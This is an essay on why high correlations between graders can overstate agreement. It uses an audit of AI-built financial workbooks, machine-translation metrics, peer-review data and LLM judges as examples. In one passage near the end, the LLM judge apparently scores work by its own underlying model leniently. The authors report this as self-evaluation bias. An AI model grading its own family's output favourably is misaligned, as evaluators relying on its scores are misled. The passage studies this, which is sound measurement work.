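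The assumption of equal spread matters too. If the annotators avoided very low marks, as grader Z did, their scores might have a standard deviation of 6.5 instead of 13. The correlation could still be 0.965, but 95% of the differences would fall within 13.6 points of the average difference, a range twice as wide as before. The published scores may also be averages of two or three annotators' marks, in which case individual annotators' marks probably varied somewhat more than the published scores do.

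The square root in the formula also makes small changes in r near 1 matter more than they seem to. Bland and Altman mention an earlier study in which two breathing meters correlated at 0.992. When the researchers connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, r rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". Bland and Altman took this as a reason to rethink what counts as a high correlation. If the two meters' readings were equally spread, the increase in r means the typical difference between them shrank by almost 30%.

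### An exam in which r did not mislead

A high r often goes with close agreement, but confirming this requires other measures. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* reports both r and an agreement ICC for three human markers, who independently scored 1,200 answers from a computing exam. Both values were 0.949. If one marker had been much more lenient or had used a much narrower range of marks, the ICC would have been lower than r.

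The differences in marks were small as well. Questions were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, and the markers differed by an average of 0.028 points per answer. They were this close partly because many answers were easy to mark, since about three-quarters received either zero or full marks. The average bias between markers was 0.008 points. Its confidence interval does not include zero, so the difference in leniency was probably real, but it was far too small to matter on any one question.

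The difference between markers mattered slightly more once they added up the scores for each student's answers. The most lenient marker's average was 5.54 out of 10, compared with 5.33 and 5.36 for the other two. The pass mark was 5, close to the middle of the class, and the most lenient marker failed 39.1% of students while the strictest failed 44.8%. These percentages fit a class of 87, where the failures would be 34 and 39 students. Even with agreement this good, a few students near the boundary could pass or fail depending on who marked their paper.

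The study used the consistency ICC for its LLM judges, on the grounds that a judge who is always too harsh is easy to correct by adding points. Without a rubric, the model GLM 5 had a consistency ICC of 0.79 with the human markers, but it would have failed 52.9% of the students, compared with 42.5% on the humans' average marks. The consistency ICC does not measure this overall harshness, but the study also reported that GLM 5 marked each answer 0.093 points too low on average, which is the figure a teacher would need to correct its marks.

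## How does the choice of graded work raise or lower a correlation?

Two graders can be as accurate on one set of workbooks as on another, yet their scores can correlate at 0.98 on the first set and 0.68 on the second. The correlation is higher when the workbooks differ more in quality. This is why readings from Bland and Altman's breathing meters could correlate at 0.94 and still agree poorly. Whoever chooses the workbooks for an audit therefore affects the correlation, usually without meaning to, as does whoever decides how to pool, select or average the scores.

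### The same error on mixed and similar work

The differences between two graders' scores have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) that depends on the spread of each grader's scores and on the correlation:

$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

If both graders have the same standard deviation, *s*, the right-hand side becomes 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives

$$r = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{diff}}^2}{2s^2}$$

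The numerator of the fraction is the graders' error, excluding any constant leniency, and the denominator depends on how much the scores vary, which depends mostly on how much the workbooks themselves vary.

Suppose the differences between the two graders' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 20, as in the mixed set, r is 1 − 16/800, or 0.98. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, r is 1 − 16/50, or 0.68. A four-point disagreement rarely changes which of two workbooks scores higher in the mixed set, but it often does in the other set because the workbooks are so close.

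Both figures are correct. The 0.98 fairly describes the task of separating usable workbooks from hopeless ones, where the set is mixed. For choosing between two good agents, 0.68 is the better guide because the grader has to tell similar workbooks apart.

### FrontierFinance without its two worst workbooks

Krumdick and colleagues published 20 scores for AI work, and two workbooks by Opus 4.6 account for 58% of the variance in them. Its Merck model scored 36.5% and its Walgreens buyout scored 35.3%. Without these two, the standard deviation falls from about 13 percentage points to about 8.

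The table shows what r would be if the differences between the graders' scores and the lead expert's kept their estimated standard deviation of 3.4 points on other selections from the same audit. It assumes that the reported 0.965 came from all 20 workbooks.

| Workbooks | Number | Standard deviation of scores | r with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI workbooks | 20 | 13.0 | 0.965 |
| AI workbooks without the two lowest | 18 | 8.2 | 0.91 |
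| Opus 4.6 only | 10 | 14.9 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 10 | 9.3 | 0.93 |
| Professionals only | 10 | 6.2 | 0.84 |

The correlation of 0.986 among the primary graders would fall to 0.965 without the two lowest workbooks.

The annotators did not grade the professionals' workbooks. If they had done so just as accurately, their correlation with the expert would have been about 0.84, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that they were worse at grading human work. Correlations will also fall as agents improve and stop producing workbooks that score 35%, even if graders are equally careful.

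These figures assume that the graders' error is the same size for good and bad workbooks, which may not be true. Graders might easily agree that a workbook is terrible, or they might disagree widely about how many points it can still earn. If most of the disagreement was about the two worst workbooks, removing them could raise r. Checking this would require the individual scorecards.

### Outliers in machine translation

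Machine translation researchers ran into this problem years ago. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. From 2014, it judged each metric by the Pearson correlation between the metric's scores and human scores for a group of translation systems.

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the 2019 results. The English-to-German results covered 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest. Across all the systems, a metric called YiSi-2 correlated with human scores at 0.92. Without the two bad systems, its correlation was −0.01. It had correctly given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the others were unrelated to human judgments. BLEU, the most widely used metric, fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while a stronger metric called ESIM fell only from 0.99 to 0.93.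 The two outliers had made YiSi-2 look good and hidden most of the difference between BLEU and ESIM.

An outlier can also lower r. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics gave one poor system too high a score. Removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

Very small groups of similar systems gave almost arbitrary correlations. In translation from German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, a group that differs by only one system, the correlation was −1. Mathur and colleagues attributed much of this instability to chance, since each group had only four systems of similar quality.

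They recommended removing outliers before calculating r, using a rule that the outliers themselves barely affect. The rule finds each system's distance from the median score. It then multiplies the median of those distances by 1.483, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, and removes any system whose distance is more than 2.5 times that result.

FrontierFinance's AI workbooks have a median score of 71.0, and the median distance from it is 5.6, so the rule removes any workbook more than about 20.8 points from the median. That excludes the Merck and Walgreens workbooks and GPT-5.4's Rackspace model, which scored 49.2%. With the same grading error as before, r for the remaining 17 workbooks would be about 0.86.

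Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores. A system on which the metric and the human graders strongly disagree may look like an outlier, but the disagreement may be a real mistake by the metric, and removing the system would hide it. An audit has another reason to be cautious about removing outliers, because a workbook that scores 35% is one of its findings. Reporting r with and without such workbooks avoids hiding them and shows how much the correlation depends on them.

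WMT has since changed its measure. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) reports that researchers introduced pairwise accuracy in 2021. This is the share of pairs of systems that a metric puts in the same order as human graders do. It limits the influence of outliers because each pair counts once, however far apart the two systems are. Twenty workbooks form 190 pairs. The two worst workbooks account for 58% of the variance but appear in only 37 of the pairs, about a fifth.

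A refinement called soft pairwise accuracy followed in 2024. For each pair of systems, it compares the confidence that one is better based on human scores with the confidence based on the metric's scores. A metric is therefore penalized only slightly for misordering two systems that are nearly tied. WMT adopted it that year as its official measure for comparing metrics on whole systems.

The choice of systems still matters. People judge a translation on adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally). Shayegh and Kazemi explain that the overall human ranking mostly follows whichever of these varies more among the chosen systems, so metrics sensitive to that quality do best. They propose weighting the systems differently to control the balance between adequacy and fluency.

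### Gates and rubrics of different sizes

A gate that gives failed work a zero creates outliers. If the Merck and Walgreens workbooks had both failed the gate and both graders had given them zero, the standard deviation of the 20 scores would rise from 13 to about 23, and r would be about 0.99. The graders would be no more accurate on the other 18 workbooks, where their correlation would still be 0.91. The extra agreement would come from noticing, for example, that a workbook used the wrong year's filing, which is much easier than judging how well somebody built a debt schedule.

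The published FrontierFinance scores include no zeros, so this did not raise r if the team calculated it from those percentages.

Gates can also lower a correlation. Suppose the graders score those 18 workbooks and then a nineteenth, which one grader fails at the gate and the other gives 70%. Their correlation falls from 0.91 to about 0.41. That one disagreement about a filing would make the graders look unreliable on the other 18 workbooks too.

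Pooling raw points from rubrics with different maximums, as FrontierFinance may have done, can raise r even more. Suppose half the workbooks have a maximum of 940 points, like the buyout models, and half have an invented maximum of 400. Scores average 66% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

Both graders will then give about 620 points to a typical workbook of the larger type and about 264 to one of the smaller type. Even if their percentages were unrelated, their raw points would correlate at about 0.78. A raw-point correlation of 0.965 would require their percentages to correlate at only about 0.84.

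### Selecting pairs by how much they disagree

Selecting pairs of scores by how much they differ can produce almost any correlation. *DeepInstructor* (Pei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to evaluate research ideas automatically, analyzed human reviews of 19,433 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It compared every pair of reviewers who had scored the same paper, 112,001 pairs in all, and grouped the pairs by the size of the difference between their scores.

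| Difference between the two scores | Share of pairs | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 46.3% | 0.33 |
| 4 or more | 19.7% | −0.60 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.18 |

Grouping reviewer pairs by how much their scores differed produces most of this pattern, although Pei and colleagues treat the −0.60 as evidence of a fundamental flaw in correlation coefficients. Reviewers who gave identical scores must correlate perfectly. If two reviewers differ by at least four points on a scale where most scores are fairly close together, one is usually above average and the other below, which makes the correlation negative. Mathematically, r is negative when the variance of the differences is more than twice the variance of the scores. The correlation for all pairs, 0.18, is the one that describes the reviewers, and it shows that they agreed weakly about which papers were better.

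Pei and colleagues prefer to report that 80% of pairs were within two points of each other. This is easier to understand than r, but when most papers get similar scores, the small variation raises this share while lowering r. The scores appear to have a standard deviation of about 1.8. Reviewers who scored at random with that spread would be within two points of each other roughly three-quarters of the time.

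An audit can select work this way by accident. If the lead expert scores only the workbooks that the primary graders found hard to settle, r will probably be lower than it would be across all the workbooks. If the team leaves out workbooks on which the graders couldn't agree, r will be higher.

### Averages that include the grader

A grader's scores nearly always correlate better with a group average than with another grader's scores, partly because averaging cancels out individual errors. But if the average includes the grader's own scores, some of the correlation comes from comparing those scores with themselves.

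*LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models can recreate long web pages from screenshots. In its human evaluation, three annotators scored 100 generated pages. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.85 and with the average of all three at 0.92 to 0.95. Zhao and colleagues took the higher correlations with the average as a sign that averaging had suppressed individual noise.

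Simple arithmetic predicts almost exactly that improvement. If three annotators have equal spread and each pair correlates at *q*, each annotator's correlation with the average of all three is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2q}{3}}$$

The average correlation between annotators, *q*, was 0.81, which gives a correlation of 0.93 between each annotator and the average, in the middle of the reported range. If *q* were zero, meaning the annotators' scores were uncorrelated, each annotator would still correlate with the average at 0.58.

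Comparing each annotator with the average of the other two avoids the problem. If the annotators' scores were equally spread, the published correlations imply values of about 0.82 to 0.87 for this comparison. Averaging probably made the human scores more reliable, but 0.92 to 0.95 is not a fair measure of how well one annotator can reproduce the others' judgement.

### One grader or a panel

Even when nobody is compared with themselves, an average of several graders is more reliable than one grader. If *R* is the reliability of a single grader's scores, measured with an intraclass correlation, then the reliability of an average of *k* similar graders is

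$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula describes what happens when graders' separate errors partly cancel out, which doesn't require any of them to grade better.

*DEER*, a benchmark for research reports written by AI, had five LLM judges score the same reports under four versions of its method (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Across the versions, the reliability of a single judge ranged from 0.37 to 0.56, and the reliability of the five judges' average ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. For five judges, the Spearman-Brown formula turns 0.37 into 0.75 and 0.56 into 0.86, so averaging explains nearly all of the increase.

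Han and colleagues report both sets of figures, and both are correct. Which set applies depends on whose scores the evaluation uses. DEER's main results for report quality come from one judge, GPT-5.2, so the relevant reliability for the full method is about 0.56. It would be 0.87 if all five judges scored every report and the benchmark used their average.

Averaging matters much less for FrontierFinance, if 0.986 is a fair estimate of how closely two annotators agree. If the team got 0.965 by comparing the expert with the average of two annotators, one annotator alone would have correlated with the expert at about 0.962. There is little error for averaging to cancel when single graders already agree this closely.

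### How precisely 20 workbooks fix r

Another sample of workbooks would give a different r, even with the same graders and the same mix of good and bad work. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is a transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of *z* is approximately 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of workbooks. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting the results back to correlations, gives a 95% confidence interval. For r = 0.965, *z* is about 2.01, and the intervals are:

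| Independent workbooks | 95% confidence interval for r = 0.965 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 to nearly 1 |
| 10 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

The intervals extend much further below 0.965 than above it, because r cannot be greater than 1. Appendix C doesn't give the number of workbooks, so readers can't tell which row applies.

A correlation between a few averages can be high even when graders disagree about individual items. Zhao and colleagues compared their LLM judge, GPT-4o, with a second, Gemini-3-Flash. Both judges scored 100 generated pages from four AI models, and the models' average scores from the two judges correlated at 0.992. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their evaluation was robust to the choice of judge. But the correlation used only four points, so its confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to nearly 1, and averaging had already removed much of the judges' disagreement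 about individual pages. The judges also ranked the top two models in opposite orders, although those two were only 0.03 points apart.

Even with 45 reports, a correlation is quite uncertain. In DEER, two human experts rated each of 45 reports, and their ratings correlated at 0.81, with a confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.89. That interval includes 0.73, the average correlation between the LLM judges and the human experts, so the data don't firmly establish that the judges agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

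The interval for 20 workbooks assumes that they are independent, but FrontierFinance's 20 AI workbooks come from ten tasks. The two workbooks for the Electronic Arts buyout share the same company, instructions and rubric. If one grader thinks management's revenue guidance justifies a growth forecast and another doesn't, they may disagree in the same way about both workbooks. The second workbook then adds little information about how well the graders agree.

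The two agents' published scores for the same task correlate weakly, at about 0.23, though ten tasks are too few to estimate that correlation well. Similar scores also matter less here than similar disagreements between graders, which can't be measured from the published scores. If graders' disagreements were nearly identical for both workbooks in a task, the evidence would be closer to 10 independent workbooks than to 20, and the lower end of the interval would be nearer 0.85 than 0.91. It could be lower still, because the two tasks of each type share a rubric, so the audit tests graders on only five rubrics.

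Fisher's method also assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, but these do not, because two workbooks scored near 35% and most of the others scored above 60%. The interval applies only to other workbooks with the same mix of quality. It does not account for a change in that mix, such as a new generation of agents that never scores below 60%.

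## For which conclusions is a high correlation enough?

A high correlation between graders is enough for ranking AI systems if the same graders scored all of them and were equally strict with each. It is not enough for comparing groups that different graders scored, deciding whether work passes a threshold, or saying what is wrong with it. Krumdick and colleagues draw all four kinds of conclusion from the FrontierFinance grades, but their two correlations support only the ranking of GPT-5.4 above Opus 4.6.

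### The case for correlation

Some researchers think it is too much to demand that graders agree. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers that used people to judge computer-generated text. Only 24 reported how well the judges agreed, and most of the reported data would have been too unreliable to use under a common standard that requires agreement of at least 0.67.

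Amidei and colleagues think this standard doesn't suit the material, since reasonable people differ over how fluent a sentence is, partly because of their education and background. A strict judge and a lenient one may notice the same differences between sentences. A correlation measures whether one judge's scores predict the other's, which is what matters in that case. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), by the same three researchers, had already questioned whether more agreement makes an evaluation more valuable.

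Their best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts rated from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement and corrects for chance, was only 0.52. But a rank correlation called Gamma was 0.98. Gamma uses every pair of descriptions to which both judges gave different ratings. If the judges put *C* of these pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite orders, then

$$\text{Gamma} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

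A Gamma of 0.98 means that two experts typically ordered 99 of every 100 such pairs the same way. When the experts disagreed about a description, the second rated it higher than the first, and the third rated it higher than the second. A reader could have used any one expert's ratings to find out which of two programs described images better, so the ratings were worth keeping.

The two statistics exaggerate the contrast. Fleiss' kappa treats a 1 against a 2 the same as a 1 against a 4, while Gamma ignores ties, which are common on a four-point scale. On a yes-or-no scale, Gamma can be 1 even if one judge accepts two sentences out of ten and another accepts those two and seven more. Similarly, in a pilot study by Amidei and colleagues, three native English speakers judged whether ten questions were fluent, and their Gamma was 1 although their kappa was below 0.4. One of them never gave a higher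 mark than the other two.

Despite their paper's title, Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting both correlation and agreement. James gives correlation less weight, treating it as a sign of association but not of reliability in the strict sense.

### Estimating and removing severity

Stemler (2004) explains in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* that judges who reach consensus, meaning that they give the same scores, can divide the remaining work. For 100 exams, Stemler suggests that each judge mark 35 alone and that both mark the other 30, to check that they still agree.

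If judges are consistent but one is stricter, researchers have to correct for severity before combining their scores. Adding points to the stricter judge's marks is fair, but it isn't enough if that judge also uses a narrower range.

Stemler's third category, measurement, uses all the judges' scores, including the discrepant ones, to estimate the quality of each piece of work. A common method is the many-facet Rasch model. For a rubric with levels, it can be written as

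$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = B - D - C - F_k$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that a grader gives a piece of work level *k* on a criterion, and *P<sub>k−1</sub>* is the probability of the level below. *B* is the quality of the work, *D* is the difficulty of the criterion, *C* is the grader's severity and *F<sub>k</sub>* is the difficulty of the step up to level *k*. If one grader is equally likely to give a workbook either of two neighbouring levels, a grader one unit more severe would choose the upper of the two about 27% of the time.

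Software estimates all these quantities together, but it can separate a grader's severity from the quality of the work only if shared workbooks link the graders. If Ann and Ben both grade some workbooks, and Ben and Cara both grade others, the software can compare Ann with Cara through Ben. If Ann grades only human work and Cara grades only AI work, and no other grader links them, low scores for the AI work could mean either that it is worse or that Cara is stricter.

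The basic model also has a single severity for each grader. A grader who is lenient about forecasts and harsh about formulas has to be modeled with a separate severity for each category.

### Ranking systems that the same graders scored

A high Pearson correlation between graders supports a ranking of systems because the differences it ignores don't change the order. If a grader takes five points off everything, every system's average falls by five points and the order stays the same. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order either.

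Even a perfect rank correlation, such as a Gamma of 1, doesn't guarantee that two graders agree on which system has the higher average score. Suppose one grader gives system P's two workbooks 50 and 90, and system Q's 65 and 70. A second grader gives the same scores, except for a 72 in place of the 90. Both graders put the four workbooks in the same order, but P has the higher average with the first grader (70 against 67.5) and Q with the second (67.5 against 61).

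In FrontierFinance, GPT-5.4 averaged 9.1 points more than Opus 4.6 and scored higher on eight of the ten tasks. If the differences between individual annotator scores and the lead expert's scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as estimated earlier, using the expert's scores instead would probably change that lead by at most about three points. This assumes that the same annotators graded both agents' workbooks for each task, which Appendix C does not specify.

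The number of tasks limits this conclusion more than the choice of grader does. GPT-5.4's lead varied so much from task to task that its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 20 points. The correlation makes it likely that another grader would also have put GPT-5.4 ahead on these ten tasks, but it might not lead on ten different tasks.

### Comparing groups that different graders scored

The professionals' 6.3-point lead over GPT-5.4 includes any difference in how harshly the finance expert and the annotators grade, and a correlation can't show how much of the lead comes from that difference.

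Krumdick and colleagues may already have the scores they need to adjust the human–AI gap for differences between graders. If the lead expert whose scores were used to calculate the 0.965 correlation was also the finance expert who graded the professionals' workbooks, then one person scored both human and AI workbooks. The team could calculate how much higher or lower that expert scored the AI workbooks than the annotators did, and adjust the gap by that amount.

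If they were different people, someone would have to grade more workbooks. If the finance expert graded ten of the AI workbooks, and the standard deviation were still 3.4 points, we could estimate the average difference in severity to within about 2.4 points. That would take 25 hours, at two and a half hours per workbook.

Even if the graders were equally strict, ten tasks are too few to show whether the professionals did better than GPT-5.4, because the 95% interval for their lead runs from about −2 to 14 points. Their lead over Opus 4.6 is 15.4 points, with an interval of about 5 to 26. Lenient grading could explain all of that lead only if the expert was about 15 points more lenient than the annotators. We can therefore be fairly confident that the professionals did better than Opus 4.6, but not that they did better than GPT-5.4.

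### Passing a threshold

A manager often wants to know whether a piece of work is good enough, rather than which of two is better. The answer depends on how strict the grader is, even if one grader scores everything. The table shows how the published scores would change if the annotators had marked every workbook five points lower or higher. The correlations would be the same in every row.

| Annotators' marks | GPT-5.4 workbooks at 70% or above | Opus 4.6 workbooks at 70% or above | GPT-5.4 workbooks below 68.5% | Opus 4.6 workbooks below 68.5% |
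|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| As published | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 points higher | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

With a pass mark of 70%, between 6 and 13 of the 20 AI workbooks would pass. Removing the difference in severity would not settle every case. Six workbooks scored within 3.4 points of 70%, so ordinary disagreement could easily change whether they pass.

The columns for 68.5% are relevant to the choice between repairing a workbook and rebuilding it. Graders wanted to rebuild one of the professionals' workbooks, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's, and the same number from each scored below 68.5%. Krumdick and colleagues say that the judgement came from the graders' reviews and mention no cutoff, so the match may be a coincidence, or graders may have wanted to rebuild the workbooks they had scored lowest.

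If the rebuild decisions did follow the totals, the contrast between the agents would hold under harsher or more lenient grading, since Opus 4.6 has at least three more workbooks below the line than GPT-5.4 in every row. The contrast between GPT-5.4 and the professionals would depend on how harshly the finance expert graded. With marks five points lower, three of the professionals' workbooks would have fallen below the line, compared with two of GPT-5.4's.

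If the rebuild decisions didn't follow the totals, the correlations are even weaker evidence that graders agreed on which workbooks to rebuild. Two graders could each want to rebuild six of Opus 4.6's ten workbooks but have only two of those in common.

### Saying what is wrong with the work

Stemler notes that a Pearson correlation covers one pair of judges and one item at a time. Calculating it separately for each criterion can reveal problems that are hidden in total scores. Amidei and colleagues did this with the scores that six judges gave to computer-generated questions. On the criterion of variety, one judge's scores correlated well with those of two other judges but poorly with those of another two. Amidei and colleagues suspected that the two judges with poor correlations had misunderstood the criterion, and advised caution with their scores for it.

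Even when graders give the same score on one criterion, they may have found different faults. Two annotators might both give a workbook 10 of the 30 points for auditability, one because it has hidden fixed values and the other because its calculations are in a confusing order. A developer trying to improve the agent would need to know which fault each annotator found.

Anyone with the workbook can confirm some faults, such as hidden rows, without relying on a correlation between graders. It is harder to tell how often agents make these mistakes, because the count depends on whether all the graders looked for them.

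### FrontierFinance's LLM judge

The detailed rubric raised the LLM judge's correlation with the human grades from 0.204 to 0.627, but the judge still consistently gave higher scores than people did. Krumdick and colleagues used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it tools for reading Excel files and looking up company filings. In one version, it scored each workbook from 0 to 100 using brief guidelines by someone without financial expertise, and in the other, it worked through the rubric one category at a time.

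The published averages don't measure how much higher the judge scores the same work than human graders do, because the judge's averages cover all 25 tasks and the human averages cover only 10. The judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%, while the human graders gave them 70.9% and 61.8%. The gaps between these averages combine the judge's leniency with any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks.

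The averages for discounted cash flow models set a minimum for the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. The judge gave GPT-5.4's five workbooks of this type an average of 97.4%. Even if it gave three of them full marks, its grades for the two that people also graded must have averaged at least 93.5%. The human grades for those two averaged 74.6%, so the judge's average was at least about 19 points higher. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives a minimum of about 19 points too.

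Subtracting a fixed number of points from the judge's scores would not fully correct them, because they are only loosely related to the human scores. If the 0.627 correlation comes from the 20 AI workbooks, even the best straight-line correction would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Giving every workbook the average human score would leave errors with a standard deviation of 13 points.

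The judge also seems to grade some systems more leniently than others, which makes even its rankings doubtful. It gave workbooks by Sonnet 4.6, the model it runs on, an average of 84.0%, slightly higher than Opus 4.6's average. Krumdick and colleagues found evidence of "significant self-evaluation bias", so they left Sonnet 4.6 out of one of their comparisons. No person graded Sonnet 4.6's workbooks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

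### The rule in automated essay scoring

Testing companies have used software to score essays for decades, and they check average scores as well as correlations. A widely used rule comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), researchers at the testing organization ETS, summarize it in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. It has three conditions:

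- The automated and human scores must have a correlation of at least 0.70, or a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70. This kappa measures agreement and penalizes large differences more heavily than small ones.
- Agreement between the software and a person must be less than 0.10 below agreement between two people.
- The average automated score must be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

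The judge in FrontierFinance fails the first condition, with a correlation of 0.627. It fails the second by a wide margin, since the annotators correlated with one another at 0.986. The AI scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the last condition allows an average difference of two points. On the discounted cash flow models, the average difference is roughly ten times that limit.

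The rule is for software, but it is also a useful check on people. The annotators' correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert easily meets the first condition. Appendix C does not report whether their average was within two points of the expert's.

Some uses of automated scores don't require their average to match the human average. Casabianca and colleagues explain that the scale is unimportant if a later statistical step puts the scores on a common scale. They also warn that automated scores can meet the usual thresholds and still poorly predict the scores human raters would give on average, as happened with one test item that had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages. Testing authorities still report several statistics together. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, quadratic weighted kappa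 and the standardized difference in averages.

### A claim limited to direction

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* shows how a team can match its claim to its evidence. The benchmark has 615 questions from business school cases, and an LLM judge scores the answers. To check the judge, three people independently wrote rubrics for the same ten answers and then graded the answers. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs and were 6.4 points higher on average. Only 40% of the judge's scores were within ten points of a human's, but the humans were that close to one another only 46.7% of the time.

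The benchmark's developers therefore claim only that the judge is "directionally aligned" with experts. Even that claim rests on little human evidence. With ten answers, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9.

A comparison of three LLM judges, each of which graded three models' answers to all 615 questions, gives better support for the rankings. The judges' scores for individual questions correlated at about 0.61, and the judges ranked the models identically on 35% of questions, but all three put the models' overall averages in the same order. Over hundreds of questions, much of the disagreement averages out, so a ranking can be stable even when the correlation between graders is modest, although averaging doesn't remove a preference that all three judges share.

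The same study also calls AI performance on this work "already high", citing scores above 87% for the best models. Directional agreement can't support that claim about the level of performance. If the judge is 6.4 points too lenient on the whole benchmark, human graders would have given those models about 81% or 82%. The finding that OpenAI's models improved by 23 points in two years is better supported, because the same judge scored every model and any constant leniency cancels out.

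## How can totals agree when judgements of construction do not?

Graders can disagree about construction and still produce totals that correlate highly, because a category whose scores vary little has little effect on the correlation. Construction scores may vary little compared with the rest. Disagreements in opposite directions can also cancel out when graders add up the points. Either could explain how FrontierFinance's graders reached correlations of 0.965 and 0.986 while disagreeing about whether workbooks were soundly built.

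### The correlation of two totals

Suppose grader A gives a workbook *x<sub>j</sub>* points in category *j* of a rubric, and grader B gives it *y<sub>j</sub>*. The covariance of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their means, and r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Each total is a sum of category scores, so the covariance of the two totals has one term for every pairing of A's categories with B's. The variance of each grader's total expands in the same way, which gives

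$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k \text{cov}(x_j, y_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k \text{cov}(x_j, x_k) \cdot \sum_j \sum_k \text{cov}(y_j, y_k)}}$$

If the categories are unrelated to one another, every term that pairs two different categories is zero. If both graders also have the same standard deviation, *s<sub>j</sub>*, in each category, and their scores for that category correlate at *r<sub>j</sub>*, the formula shrinks to

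$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_j r_j s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The correlation of the totals is then an average of the category correlations, weighted by each category's variance. The formula has no term for a category's importance.

An invented rubric has two unrelated categories, data and construction. Data scores have a standard deviation of 12 points for each grader and correlate at 0.99 between graders. Construction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points for each grader and don't correlate between graders at all. The covariance of the two graders' totals is 0.99 × 144 + 0 × 4, or 142.56, and the variance of each grader's totals is 144 + 4, or 148. The totals therefore correlate at 142.56/148, or 0.963.

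FrontierFinance reported almost exactly this correlation, 0.963, between its graders and the lead expert. A correlation of 0.963 is therefore compatible with unrelated construction scores, though the match doesn't show that those graders' scores were unrelated. If the two graders had ranked the workbooks in exactly opposite orders on construction, their totals would still have correlated at 0.94.

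The next table keeps the data category as it is and changes the construction category.

| Standard deviation of construction scores | Total r if graders agree perfectly on construction | Total r if their construction scores are unrelated | Total r if their construction scores are exactly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | about 0 |

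A reader who sees 0.96 can therefore rule out serious disagreement about construction only if construction scores varied a good deal.

Giving construction more points can help, because doubling the points for every level of a category doubles its standard deviation and quadruples its influence. But if every workbook earns about the same score for construction, there is little spread to multiply. This could easily happen in an audit of agents that share a weakness. Krumdick and colleagues found that both of their agents consistently failed to build robust models, and a fault shared by every workbook lowers the average score without adding spread. Construction could then have almost no effect on the correlation, even though it is the category that matters most to the conclusion.

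### The points for construction in the buyout rubric

The gaps between a criterion's point levels also affect how widely its scores spread. In FrontierFinance's buyout rubric, the criterion on sources awards 50, 20, 10, 5 or 0 points, so a workbook loses 30 points for one loosely labelled reference. The whole range for auditability is also 30 points.

If half the workbooks got 50 points for sources and half got 20, the standard deviation would be 15 points. If half got 20 for auditability and half got 10, it would be 5. Sources would then have nine times as much influence on the correlation as auditability. If those two criteria were unrelated and made up the whole rubric, graders who agreed perfectly on sources and not at all on auditability would have totals that correlated at 0.90.

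Construction also earns points outside auditability. The table below lists the criteria on which graders deduct points for typed-in values or constants embedded in formulas, and all four criteria in the "model engineering and reviewability" category.

| Category | Total points | Criteria that depend on construction, formulas or checks | Points on those criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 100 | None | 0 |
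| Transaction structure and valuation | 120 | Purchase price, valuation multiples, layout of deal assumptions | 65 |
| Sources and uses of money | 50 | None | 0 |
| Forecast and cash flow | 200 | Schedule for the latest year, cash flow, link to interest expense, operating assumptions | 115 |
| Debt schedule | 125 | Revolving credit line, interest calculation | 55 |
| Returns and sensitivity | 80 | Display of returns, sensitivity tables | 40 |
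| Model engineering and reviewability | 85 | Formatting, circularity switch, balance check, auditability | 85 |
| Slide presentation | 180 | None | 0 |
| Total | 940 | | 360 |

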